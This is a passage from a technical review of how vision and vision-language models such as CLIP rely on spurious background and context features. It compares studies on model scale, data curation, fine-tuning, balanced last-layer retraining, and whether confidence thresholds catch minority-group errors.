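Chance cannot explain swings of 24 or 48 points. Nearly all the UrbanCars figures are multiples of 0.8 points, which implies groups of 125 images, and with groups that size two equally good models can easily differ by about 11 points. The prompts are a more likely cause. If a model's truck and jeep prompts lie a little closer to every car picture than its sports-car and sedan prompts do, accuracy in the worst group falls even if the background matters little. The published figures for the matched sets cover only the worst group, so they can't separate this prompt bias from reliance on the shortcuts.

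The average loss of 4.2 points also comes mainly from the nine pairs of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, which lose 14.9 points on average. The other 17 pairs, from the CLIP and CLIPA families, gain 1.5. The data therefore do not support a general rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts, though the larger of two sibling models does not always perform better on its worst group.

Sarridis and colleagues also grouped the UrbanCars images by which attributes contradict the label. The table gives the rank correlation of accuracy with the number of parameters and with the number of pretraining images.

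| Attributes that contradict the car's class | Parameters | Pretraining images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Smaller object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context agrees with the label. A misleading background hardly reduces the correlation between model size and performance, but a misleading object reduces it much more, perhaps because a larger model is also better at recognizing the cow or the fire hydrant next to the car. The correlation stays slightly positive even when both attributes are misleading.

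The result for UrbanCars depends partly on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with the 80 prompt templates commonly used for ImageNet, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is weak but, with 194 models, probably not zero. The correlation with the number of pretraining images also rose, from 0.41 to 0.49. Model size still mattered less on UrbanCars than on CelebA, and less on CelebA than on ImageNet.

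Patch size had a clearer effect on UrbanCars. In seven comparisons of otherwise similar models, using patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16 lowered worst-group accuracy in six, and by 6.8 points on average across all seven. Smaller patches give the network a more detailed view of the car. On CelebA, where the face fills most of the picture, models with the larger patches did 1.6 points better.

### More pretraining images or better ones

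The number of pretraining images predicts worst-group accuracy more consistently than the number of parameters. But the averages for individual datasets suggest that much of this correlation comes from very small datasets. CommonPool is a collection of unfiltered web images that comes in several sizes, and DataComp is filtered from the same source. For DFN-2B and DFNDR-2B, a trained network selected the better image-text pairs.

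| Pretraining data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool-128M | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

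If a model classifies only 3.8% of ImageNet correctly, we can learn almost nothing about shortcuts from its errors on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars triples as the pretraining set grows from 13 million to 1 billion images. It does not improve from 1 billion to 12.8 billion, although accuracy on ImageNet and CelebA continues to rise.

Sarridis and colleagues estimate that curation adds up to 25 points, the gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute this gap to curation alone because the two datasets are similar in size. But the two figures are averages over different models, so architecture may account for part of the gap. DFNDR-2B also adds dataset reinforcement to the filtering used for DFN-2B, which leads CommonCrawl-2.5B by only 9 points.

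Other rows show no such benefit. DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B have the same UrbanCars average, although DataComp-1B is 28 points ahead on CelebA. The curated MetaCLIP-400M averages 47.5% on UrbanCars, while the loosely filtered LAION-400M averages 60.3%. Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven sets of models that differ only in their training data. Models trained on curated or larger datasets again tended to do better, but how much better varied widely with the architecture. Selecting images for quality often helps, but removing blurred pictures or bad captions does not necessarily remove the association between cows and country roads.

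### The CounterAnimal dispute

Results on the CounterAnimal dataset are more favorable to larger models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the dataset from photographs of 45 kinds of animal on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand and tested a small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. For each animal, they put photographs with the background where the model was most accurate in an "easy" group and those with the background where it was least accurate in a "hard" group. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but 70.9% of those on grass. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

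They then tested other CLIP models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The models in the first five rows below share the same pretraining data and differ mainly in size. The last column shows the odds of a correct answer in the easy group divided by the odds in the hard group.

| Model and pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
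| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-G/14, LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Among the models pretrained on LAION-2B, the error rate e on hard photographs fell from 47% for the smallest to 23% for the largest. The smallest model also uses larger patches than the others, but among the four models with 14-pixel patches, the error rate still fell from 34% for the smallest to 23% for the largest. More images from the same source made little difference. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by one point for the ViT-B/16 and by less than two for the ViT-L/14.

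Curated data helped more than model size. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B gets 19% of the hard photographs wrong, compared with 34% for the same network trained on LAION-2B. It also does better than the much larger bigG model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to the background, and report the same result on a measure that adjusts for general accuracy. The change looks smaller when measured in odds, because errors became rarer in both groups, which automatically narrows the gap in percentage points. The odds of a correct answer are still more than twice as high in the easy group for every model in the table, including the one trained on curated data.

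Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly, so similar models will tend to do badly on them too. This complicates any comparison with other types of model. ImageNet-trained models had smaller drops, about 8 points for the ConvNeXt models, but nobody searched for backgrounds that mislead ConvNeXt. Because of how they chose the backgrounds, Wang and colleagues left the ViT-B/32 network and the LAION-400M data out of their analysis of scale.

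Two later studies cast doubt on whether the background causes the whole drop. Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out and put them on plain gray. This reduced a ViT-L/14's gap between the two groups from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have closed the gap if the background were the only difference between them. By this estimate, the background accounts for a little under half of the gap, and the hard photographs are also harder for other reasons. A second test gave a modified CLIP the animal's location but left the background visible, and the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

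*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines individual errors. Its method hides one region of the image at a time from the network and records how much the similarity to the predicted class drops. If the regions that matter most lie outside the animal, the error counts as background-driven. For a ViT-B/16, only 6.2% of errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of errors on hard ones were background-driven. Because the model makes more errors on hard photographs, the gap is wider as a share of all photographs, at about 2.0% of easy ones and 3.4% of hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

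Agarwal and colleagues also built a new test set, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 different backgrounds. They tested 18 CLIP-type models on it. Multiplying each model's error rate by the background-driven share of its errors gives the background-driven errors per 100 images:

| Model, all trained on LAION-2B | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 images |
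|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |

The largest model makes slightly fewer errors in total, but just as many background-driven ones. OpenAI's three models from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 show the same pattern, with 7.3 to 7.5 background-driven errors per 100 images. Object size matters far more than model size. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the object, the background-driven share of the ViT-L/14's errors roughly doubled, to 35.5%.

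The method may miss many errors that the background contributes to. Suppose a model relies mainly on the animal but assigns jaguar and cheetah almost equal probability, so the grass determines which one it predicts. The most important region is still the animal, so the error does not count as background-driven. Rubinstein and colleagues' test would detect this effect because it removes the background altogether. This could explain why they attribute much more of the gap to the background than Agarwal and colleagues do.

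### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept images can also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 multiple-choice questions about photographs. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. An umbrella on a sunny day, for instance, might lead a model to answer that it is raining.

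For each question, an image generator then made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The team kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present. Fifteen models answered these questions about the original photographs and the generated pictures with the feature, as well as ordinary questions from the same sources. The table compares some models from the same family.

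| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

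Random guessing would score 40.7%, and no model reached that on the original photographs. GPT-4o's score there is low by design, because they are photographs it had previously got wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the generated pictures, with 51.5%. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on both kinds of misleading picture, and the two Qwen models were about equal. With only 124 questions, a difference of 6 points on the original photographs could be chance. GPT-4o did twice as well as GPT-4o-mini on the generated pictures, but the two may differ in much more than size.

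The large gap between misleading and ordinary questions overstates the effect of the misleading features. All 124 misleading questions came from a strong model's errors, so they are probably harder for other reasons too. The generated pictures without the feature would be a better comparison, but the team used them only to select the questions, and compared the 15 models' results on the misleading questions with their results on ordinary ones.

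An instruction to watch for misleading features helped chat models much more than it helped CLIP on Waterbirds. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16% to 42% on the original photographs and from 43% to 58% on the generated pictures, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by two points. These models were current in early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores don't reflect what chat models can do now.

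### Weighing the case for scale

The best evidence that more parameters help comes from tests where a model's tendency to favor one class has little effect on the results. In CounterAnimal, a model chooses among 1,000 classes, and larger models trained on the same data make far fewer errors on the hard photographs. *From What to How* (2025) measures how well CLIP's score for a class separates real examples of the class from images that merely contain something associated with it. Raising or lowering all of a class's scores by the same amount does not change this measure, and larger CLIP models consistently did better on it.

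UrbanCars and COVAR provide the main evidence against the claim that larger pretrained models rely less on the spurious attribute. UrbanCars shows no reliable gain from a larger network, although its worst-group accuracy is sensitive to prompts and to any bias toward one of the two classes. COVAR shows no fall in background-driven errors, but its method may miss background effects in close decisions.

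The two sides are compatible if larger models recognize objects better but the background still influences them about as much as before. Errors in minority groups would then become rarer because errors become rarer in every group. The nearly constant odds in CounterAnimal fit this explanation. So does Setlur and colleagues' finding that larger models' features support better worst-group accuracy when a classifier is trained on them with group labels, even where zero-shot classification is no more robust. If the explanation is right, a larger model would help most where the object is hard to recognize, and least where the attribute is itself an object that the model also learns to recognize better.

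The evidence that training data reduces reliance on shortcuts is stronger for the choice of images than for their number. The ViT-L/14 results in CounterAnimal are the clearest comparison, because curation removes more than 40% of the errors on hard photographs while the network and the approximate number of images stay the same. The UrbanCars results are less consistent, and no filter in these studies was designed to break a particular association. Someone choosing a model for a task with a known shortcut has reason to try one trained on curated data first, but the choice should still depend on the group test.

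A fall in e does not show how h, the confident share of errors, changes. In the earlier illustration with Bayes' theorem, h fell in one Waterbirds minority group and rose in the other. The same zero-shot tests could have measured h with almost no extra computation, because the cosines that determine the predicted class also give its confidence.

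## How linear probing and fine-tuning change errors on minority groups

Unlike zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe or a fine-tuned model learns its classifier from the Waterbirds labels. This training can remove errors caused by a pair of prompts that favors one kind of bird, but it can also add errors because it encourages the model to use the background as a shortcut.

A probe can learn to rely on the background even when the pretrained features describe birds well. Training raises the weight of any feature that lowers the loss on the training images, and background features lower it because only 240 of the 4,795 images have a misleading background.

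Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked whether a network that uses the background still learns to recognize the bird. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 models on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each model on ordinary test images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain gray background.

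| Backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Match the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always match | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The model that never saw a minority image recognizes birds on a gray background almost as well as the model trained on balanced backgrounds. Its features must therefore encode information about the bird, even though it misclassifies most images in its worst group. The last row shows that real backgrounds can also cause errors in a model that could not have learned this dataset's shortcut.

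Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a model's logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. The earlier illustration with Bayes' theorem assumes the same kind of addition.

### Linear probes on frozen CLIP features

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, compared zero-shot classification with ordinary linear probes on five CLIP models. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds.

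| CLIP image network | Zero-shot, worst group | Probe, worst group | Probe, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 7.9% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 62.9% | 96.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 56.8% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 66.5% | 96.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 65.9% | 97.6% |

With the ResNet-50, probing greatly increased reliance on the shortcut. The probe's accuracies are close to the 95% and 0% of a rule that uses only the background. The frozen features can support a better classifier, since Zhu and colleagues reached 61.7% worst-group accuracy by tuning the prompt on the same network with CoOp. The probe may have had too little training, since Sagawa and colleagues' network had accuracies of 93.8% and 6.7%, almost the same as the probe's, after one pass through the data.

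For the other four networks, the probe made fewer worst-group errors than the zero-shot model. Part of the gain probably comes from correcting the poor balance the prompts had set between the two classes. Model size had little further effect on the worst group. ViT-L/14 has more than three times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 and higher average accuracy, but about the same worst-group accuracy.

### Model size and pretraining data during fine-tuning

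Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the classifier, so model size could matter more than in linear probing. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks of different depths and widths until they fitted the training data. On Waterbirds, going from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 reduced the worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made no clear difference. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on either dataset, so larger networks seem to have an advantage only when pretrained.

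The amount of pretraining also matters. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned transformers and BiT models of different sizes on Waterbirds after pretraining on 1.3 million images (ImageNet-1K) or 12.8 million (ImageNet-21K). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
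| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| BiT-R101x1 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

In both model families, bigger models make fewer errors when pretrained on the larger dataset, but not consistently when pretrained on the smaller one. The base transformer's error rate in its worst group falls from 55% to 11% with more pretraining data. Some of that drop may come from image augmentation, which also differed between the two sets of transformers.

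Ghosal and colleagues measured reliance on the background more directly by pasting each of 11,788 birds onto both a land and a water scene. When the background changed, the base transformer kept 71.9% of its correct predictions with the smaller pretraining set and 93.9% with the larger one.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger models generally do better on the worst group if they have suitable pretraining and the training balances the classes. Without those conditions, larger models can do worse. In the Bayes illustration, balancing the classes would remove only 1.2 of the 4.13 in log-odds that count against a waterbird on land.

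### Why fine-tuned CLIP did badly on Waterbirds

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, more pretraining data seems to help, but CLIP is an exception. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. In one part of the study, they fine-tuned the same architecture, ViT-B, from different pretrained weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The first figure in each pair is for models they selected by worst-group accuracy on validation images, and the second is for models they selected by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels.

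| Pretraining | Images | Ordinary fine-tuning | After balanced retraining of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2% / 49.4% | 80.4% / 81.2% |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% / 69.9% | 87.2% / 88.9% |
| Hashtags, SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7% / 82.7% | 87.5% / 88.6% |
| No labels (DINO), ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 63.9% / 63.9% | 90.2% / 90.0% |
| Captions (CLIP), OpenAI | 400 million | 40.4% / 26.5% | 78.2% / 77.4% |
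| Captions (CLIP), LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 39.6% / 45.2% | 75.5% / 78.4% |

In the first three rows, worst-group accuracy rises with the amount of data, and Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining sets give better results. The CLIP models, however, were trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many images as DINO and did much worse. SWAG's images come from Instagram, so using web images does not by itself explain CLIP's worse results.

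Poor fine-tuning probably explains much of CLIP's result. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary probe on frozen ViT-B features reached 57% to 67%, so training the whole network seems to have worked less well than leaving it frozen. Yang and colleagues trained all image models with stochastic gradient descent and drew learning rates from one range. These settings may suit CLIP's transformer less well than they suit the default network, a ResNet-50.

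Two other comparisons show how much the training details matter. Ghosal and colleagues reached 89.3% and Yang and colleagues reached 69.9%, both with a base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For OpenAI's CLIP, using a different rule only for selecting the model changed worst-group accuracy by 14 points.

CLIP's features may also make the shortcut easier to learn, because captions often describe the scene and CLIP recognized backgrounds very well in the zero-shot tests. But CLIP is not a poor starting point for every task. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the LAION model's worst-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 49.2%, within the range of the other ViT-B models (40% to 53%).

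### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

The last column of the table shows how much better the same fine-tuned features can do with a different classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues developed the procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Fine-tune the network on the training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze the rest.
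3. Take held-out images with known groups. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set yields 133 per group, or 532 in total. CelebA yields 182 per group, or 728 in total.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the features of these images, with a penalty on large weights that removes many features altogether. Choose the strength of the penalty on half of the validation images, then refit on all of them.
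5. Repeat the fit with ten random draws and average the weights.

In the balanced images, the background does not predict the kind of bird, so weight on background features no longer lowers the loss. Retraining raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the shortcut had helped on majority images.

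The Bayes illustration gives similar figures. A worst-group accuracy of 74.9% corresponds to d = 3.6, where d measures how well the features separate the two kinds of bird. If the background and class frequencies had no influence, such features would give about 96% accuracy in every group. The measured figures are slightly lower, perhaps because 532 images are not enough to find the best weights.

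Retraining the final classifier of the fine-tuned CLIP models raised worst-group accuracy from 26–45% to 75–78%, so much of the failure lay in that classifier. The features must explain some of the rest, because the same procedure reached 90% with DINO's features.

Yang and colleagues got the second figure in each pair by balancing only the classes, without using group labels. This works on Waterbirds because the validation images in each class are split evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way. On CelebA, retraining with the default ResNet-50 reached 90.4% with group labels and 73.7% without them. A company whose validation images have the same shortcut as its training images should expect a result closer to CelebA's.

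Retraining the classifier also works only if the features describe the object. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, a new classifier could not reliably identify the vehicle from the features. A new classifier could identify the bottom image when the digit did not always match the label, or when the bottom image was a simpler picture.

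### Balancing the groups without labelling the training images

Zhu and colleagues' method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, estimates which group each training image belongs to. It first removes from CLIP's image features the directions that correspond to the class prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and trains a probe on what is left. The remaining features have lost much of the information about the bird, so the probe relies heavily on the background, and the images it misclassifies are likely to belong to minority groups.

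On Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50, this step flagged about 100 images, which included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. A second probe then learns to predict the estimated group instead of the class. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each group's frequency to that group's logit, so that the weights do not have to account for some groups being rare. Finally, the method adds up the weights of the groups in each class.

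This method gave all five CLIP models a worst-group accuracy between 83.5% and 87.2%. The frozen ViT-B/16 reached 84.4%, higher than the fine-tuned CLIP models reached even after balanced retraining. This is further evidence that fine-tuning damaged CLIP's features. The method still needs some group labels, because Zhu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation images to select models.

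*HSFM* (2026) improves worst-group accuracy with CLIP features by changing the image embeddings the classifier trains on. When an image generator turned the changed embeddings into pictures, waterbirds on water became waterbirds on land, a minority group the method had found by itself.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use the model's uncertainty to retrain the classifier. Images that the first model classifies correctly have a weight of 1, and images it gets wrong have a weight equal to its uncertainty, which is at most 1. The most confident errors therefore get the least weight in retraining, so measuring h, the confident share of errors, would be especially important for this method.

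### Satellite images by region

CLIP did better than other pretrained models in a test on real satellite images. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) compared models that sort such images into 62 types of land use. The training images date from before 2014 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. All the models were least accurate on images from Africa.

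They used WiSE-FT to average the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights of a CLIP ViT-B/16, with 60% zero-shot and 40% fine-tuned, so that its accuracy on older images would match that of three ImageNet-pretrained models.

| Model | Older images | 2016–2018 | 2016–2018, Africa | Mean loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 61% | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
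| DenseNet, trained for robustness | 59% | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

CLIP's advantage in Africa is 5 to 7 points, but it still gets 62% of the images wrong. The comparison does not separate the effect of CLIP's pretraining from the effect of averaging the weights. Africa is also not a minority group like those in Waterbirds, because nobody has identified a misleading attribute there. The mix of land uses changed too, with many more residential buildings in the later images.

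In Africa, the three ImageNet-pretrained models have a mean loss above 4.13 (log 62), the loss of a model that gives all 62 classes the same probability. They must therefore have given the true class a very low probability on many images. Li, Namkoong and Xia describe the ordinary DenseNet as overly confident when it is wrong.

CLIP's low loss is weaker evidence, because its temperature had been changed to make its loss on older images match the other models' (2.78 instead of 1.6). If this change flattened CLIP's probabilities, it made very high losses less likely regardless of what the model had learned.

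### Comparing the methods by their errors and confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of using the same frozen CLIP models. The table gives e in the worst group, first for the ResNet-50 and then for the larger ViT-L/14.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 46% / 74% | 45% / 73% |
| Ordinary linear probe | 92% / 34% | 88% / 72% |
| Average of zero-shot and probe weights | 50% / 34% | 14% / 20% |
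| Balanced retraining | 27% / 10% | 20% / 14% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 16% / 13% | 9% / 10% |

Retraining the classifier on images with group labels is worthwhile when a few hundred are available. Without group labels, an ordinary linear probe is risky because it can halve the errors or double them. Fine-tuning all of CLIP is even riskier, judging by the 55% to 74% error rates in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, though a better training recipe might avoid this.

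Averaging the weights of the zero-shot model and the linear probe worked surprisingly well on CelebA, even though each did badly on its own. With two classes, the average of two linear classifiers misclassifies every image that both get wrong. With ViT-L/14, the zero-shot model and the probe must therefore have shared errors on at most 20% of the images in any group, and otherwise failed on different images.

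None of these comparisons reports h, so how each method changes it remains largely unknown. Fine-tuning may well raise it, because networks that classify every training image correctly often become very confident. Ghosal and colleagues' larger transformers did classify every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups.

According to the Bayes illustration, balanced retraining should remove the 4.13 in log-odds that counted against a waterbird on land and leave the evidence from the bird. The table uses a 90% threshold.

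| d | Ordinary training: e | Ordinary training: h | Balanced retraining: e | Balanced retraining: h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 57% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 45% | 44% | 7% | 19% |
| 4 | 17% | 39% | 2% | 24% |

Balancing the classifier should lower both e and h, because the background no longer makes the model more confident in its errors. But once the classifier is balanced, better features raise h, because they remove the low-confidence errors first and leave birds that look like the other kind. If a larger model has better features, it would then make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be confident. The confident-error rate, e × h, would still fall, from 1.8% at d = 2 to 0.5% at d = 4.

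The closest measurement, average expected calibration error (ECE), does not settle the question. In Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, balanced retraining lowered ECE from 12.9% to 7.1% on Waterbirds but raised it from 3.3% to 8.9% on CelebA. ECE does not show whether confidence was too high or too low, and a strong weight penalty could easily make confidence too low.

Project-Probe-Aggregate could make few errors but assign them too much confidence. In the illustration, each group's adjusted logit is the evidence from the bird plus the evidence from the background. Adding the logits of a class's two groups cancels the background evidence but counts the bird evidence twice. Log-odds of 1.5 (82% confidence) would become 3 (95% confidence). The predicted class would stay the same, but if it were wrong, a 90% threshold would no longer send the image to a person for review.

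## Testing whether confidence flags the minority-group errors that remain

To test whether a confidence threshold would catch each group's errors, the tester has to record the confidence of every prediction, not just count errors, and apply the same threshold to each group. Jones and colleagues did this on five datasets with known spurious attributes. Their results are still the most direct evidence on h, the share of a group's errors that pass the threshold. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, without group labels, and all the networks are small by today's standards.

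### What happens to the worst group as a model abstains

Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. For two classes, the margin's absolute value is ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class, so 90% confidence gives 1.10 and 99% gives 2.30. At a threshold t, the system keeps correct predictions with margins of t or more and errors with margins of −t or less, and abstains on the rest. Raising t from zero and plotting the accuracy of the kept predictions against coverage gives an accuracy-coverage curve for each group.

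Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the worst group did not always benefit.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Network | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color | Gender | ResNet-50 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | ResNet-50 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | DenseNet-121 | Mixed |
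| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | BERT | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | BERT | Rises slowly |

In the X-ray task, a network can look for the chest drain used to treat the fluid instead of the fluid itself. This shortcut works on 90% of the training images. The worst group tends to be patients with fluid but no drain, who may not have been treated yet. If the network confidently predicts no fluid for such a patient, a system that refers only low-confidence predictions will not send the image to a doctor.

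On CelebA, the network classified less than half of the worst group correctly even before it abstained. On MultiNLI, confidence helped somewhat. When the system abstained on half of all sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Abstaining multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by the share of correct predictions kept divided by the share of errors kept, so that ratio must have been about 1.6 in the worst group and 5.7 in the next-worst. At these ratios, a threshold that kept half of each group's correct predictions would also keep 31% of the errors in the worst group but only 9% in the next-worst.

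Jones and colleagues saw similar patterns with a different confidence score, Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much a prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off. The problem is therefore not specific to softmax probabilities.

### Why low accuracy makes errors harder to flag

The theorem on symmetric margins explains the result on CelebA. Let F(x) be the share of a group's margins that are at or below x. At threshold t, the system keeps errors equal to a share F(−t) of the group and correct predictions equal to a share 1 − F(t). If the margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean μ, then 1 − F(t) equals F(2μ − t), so among the kept predictions

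odds of being right = F(2μ − t) / F(−t)

Raising t moves both points to the left by the same distance. For a bell curve and many other distributions, F shrinks by a larger factor the further left the point is. Jones and colleagues call this condition left-log-concavity, because it requires the logarithm of F to be concave below the mean. If μ is positive, −t is the point further left, so errors disappear faster than correct predictions and accuracy rises. If μ is negative, correct predictions disappear faster and accuracy falls. With symmetric margins, μ is positive exactly when the model is right more than half the time.

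The theorem does not cover the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The networks were right on more than half of these images, but the margins had a longer tail on the wrong side. As coverage fell, accuracy first rose and then fell. A moderate confidence threshold can therefore help a group that a very strict one harms, because too many of the most confident predictions are errors.

When abstaining helps the worst group, it may help the others more. To measure this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions as the real system but spreads them over the groups without regard to membership. In the notation used here, every group gets the k and h of the whole dataset. On all five datasets, the worst group was less accurate under the real system than under this reference.

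Matching the reference is difficult when groups start with very different error rates. As the threshold rises from zero, the system first drops predictions that are close to a coin toss. If the worst group has eight times the error rate of the other groups, it must also have at least eight times their density of such predictions to match the reference. Jones and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary whenever the worst group starts above 50% accuracy.

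They also prove that if all groups' margins have the same log-concave shape, such as a bell curve, and the worst group's margins are only shifted toward the wrong side, the real system does no better than the reference at any threshold. A shortcut can therefore make minority-group errors harder to catch just by lowering all of the group's margins by the same amount, which is roughly what Jones and colleagues observed on CheXpert-device.

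### Models trained for equal accuracy across groups

If low accuracy makes a group's errors harder to flag, raising its accuracy should make them easier to flag. Jones and colleagues tested this with group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimize the highest loss of any group. It made accuracy much more similar across groups. With these models, abstaining improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, and generally improved the other groups' accuracy too. The worst group's improvement was about as large as under the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

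This suggests that e, a group's error rate, and h can fall together. The margins in the worst group also became much more like the average, with fewer confident errors. The same happens in the Bayes illustration when a classifier is retrained on balanced groups. But group DRO changes the training objective directly, and a larger pretrained model may reduce e in another way, with a different effect on h.

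A few groups were exceptions at very low coverage. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy dropped when the system kept less than 1% of the group. Jones and colleagues read the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled, which explains much of the drop.

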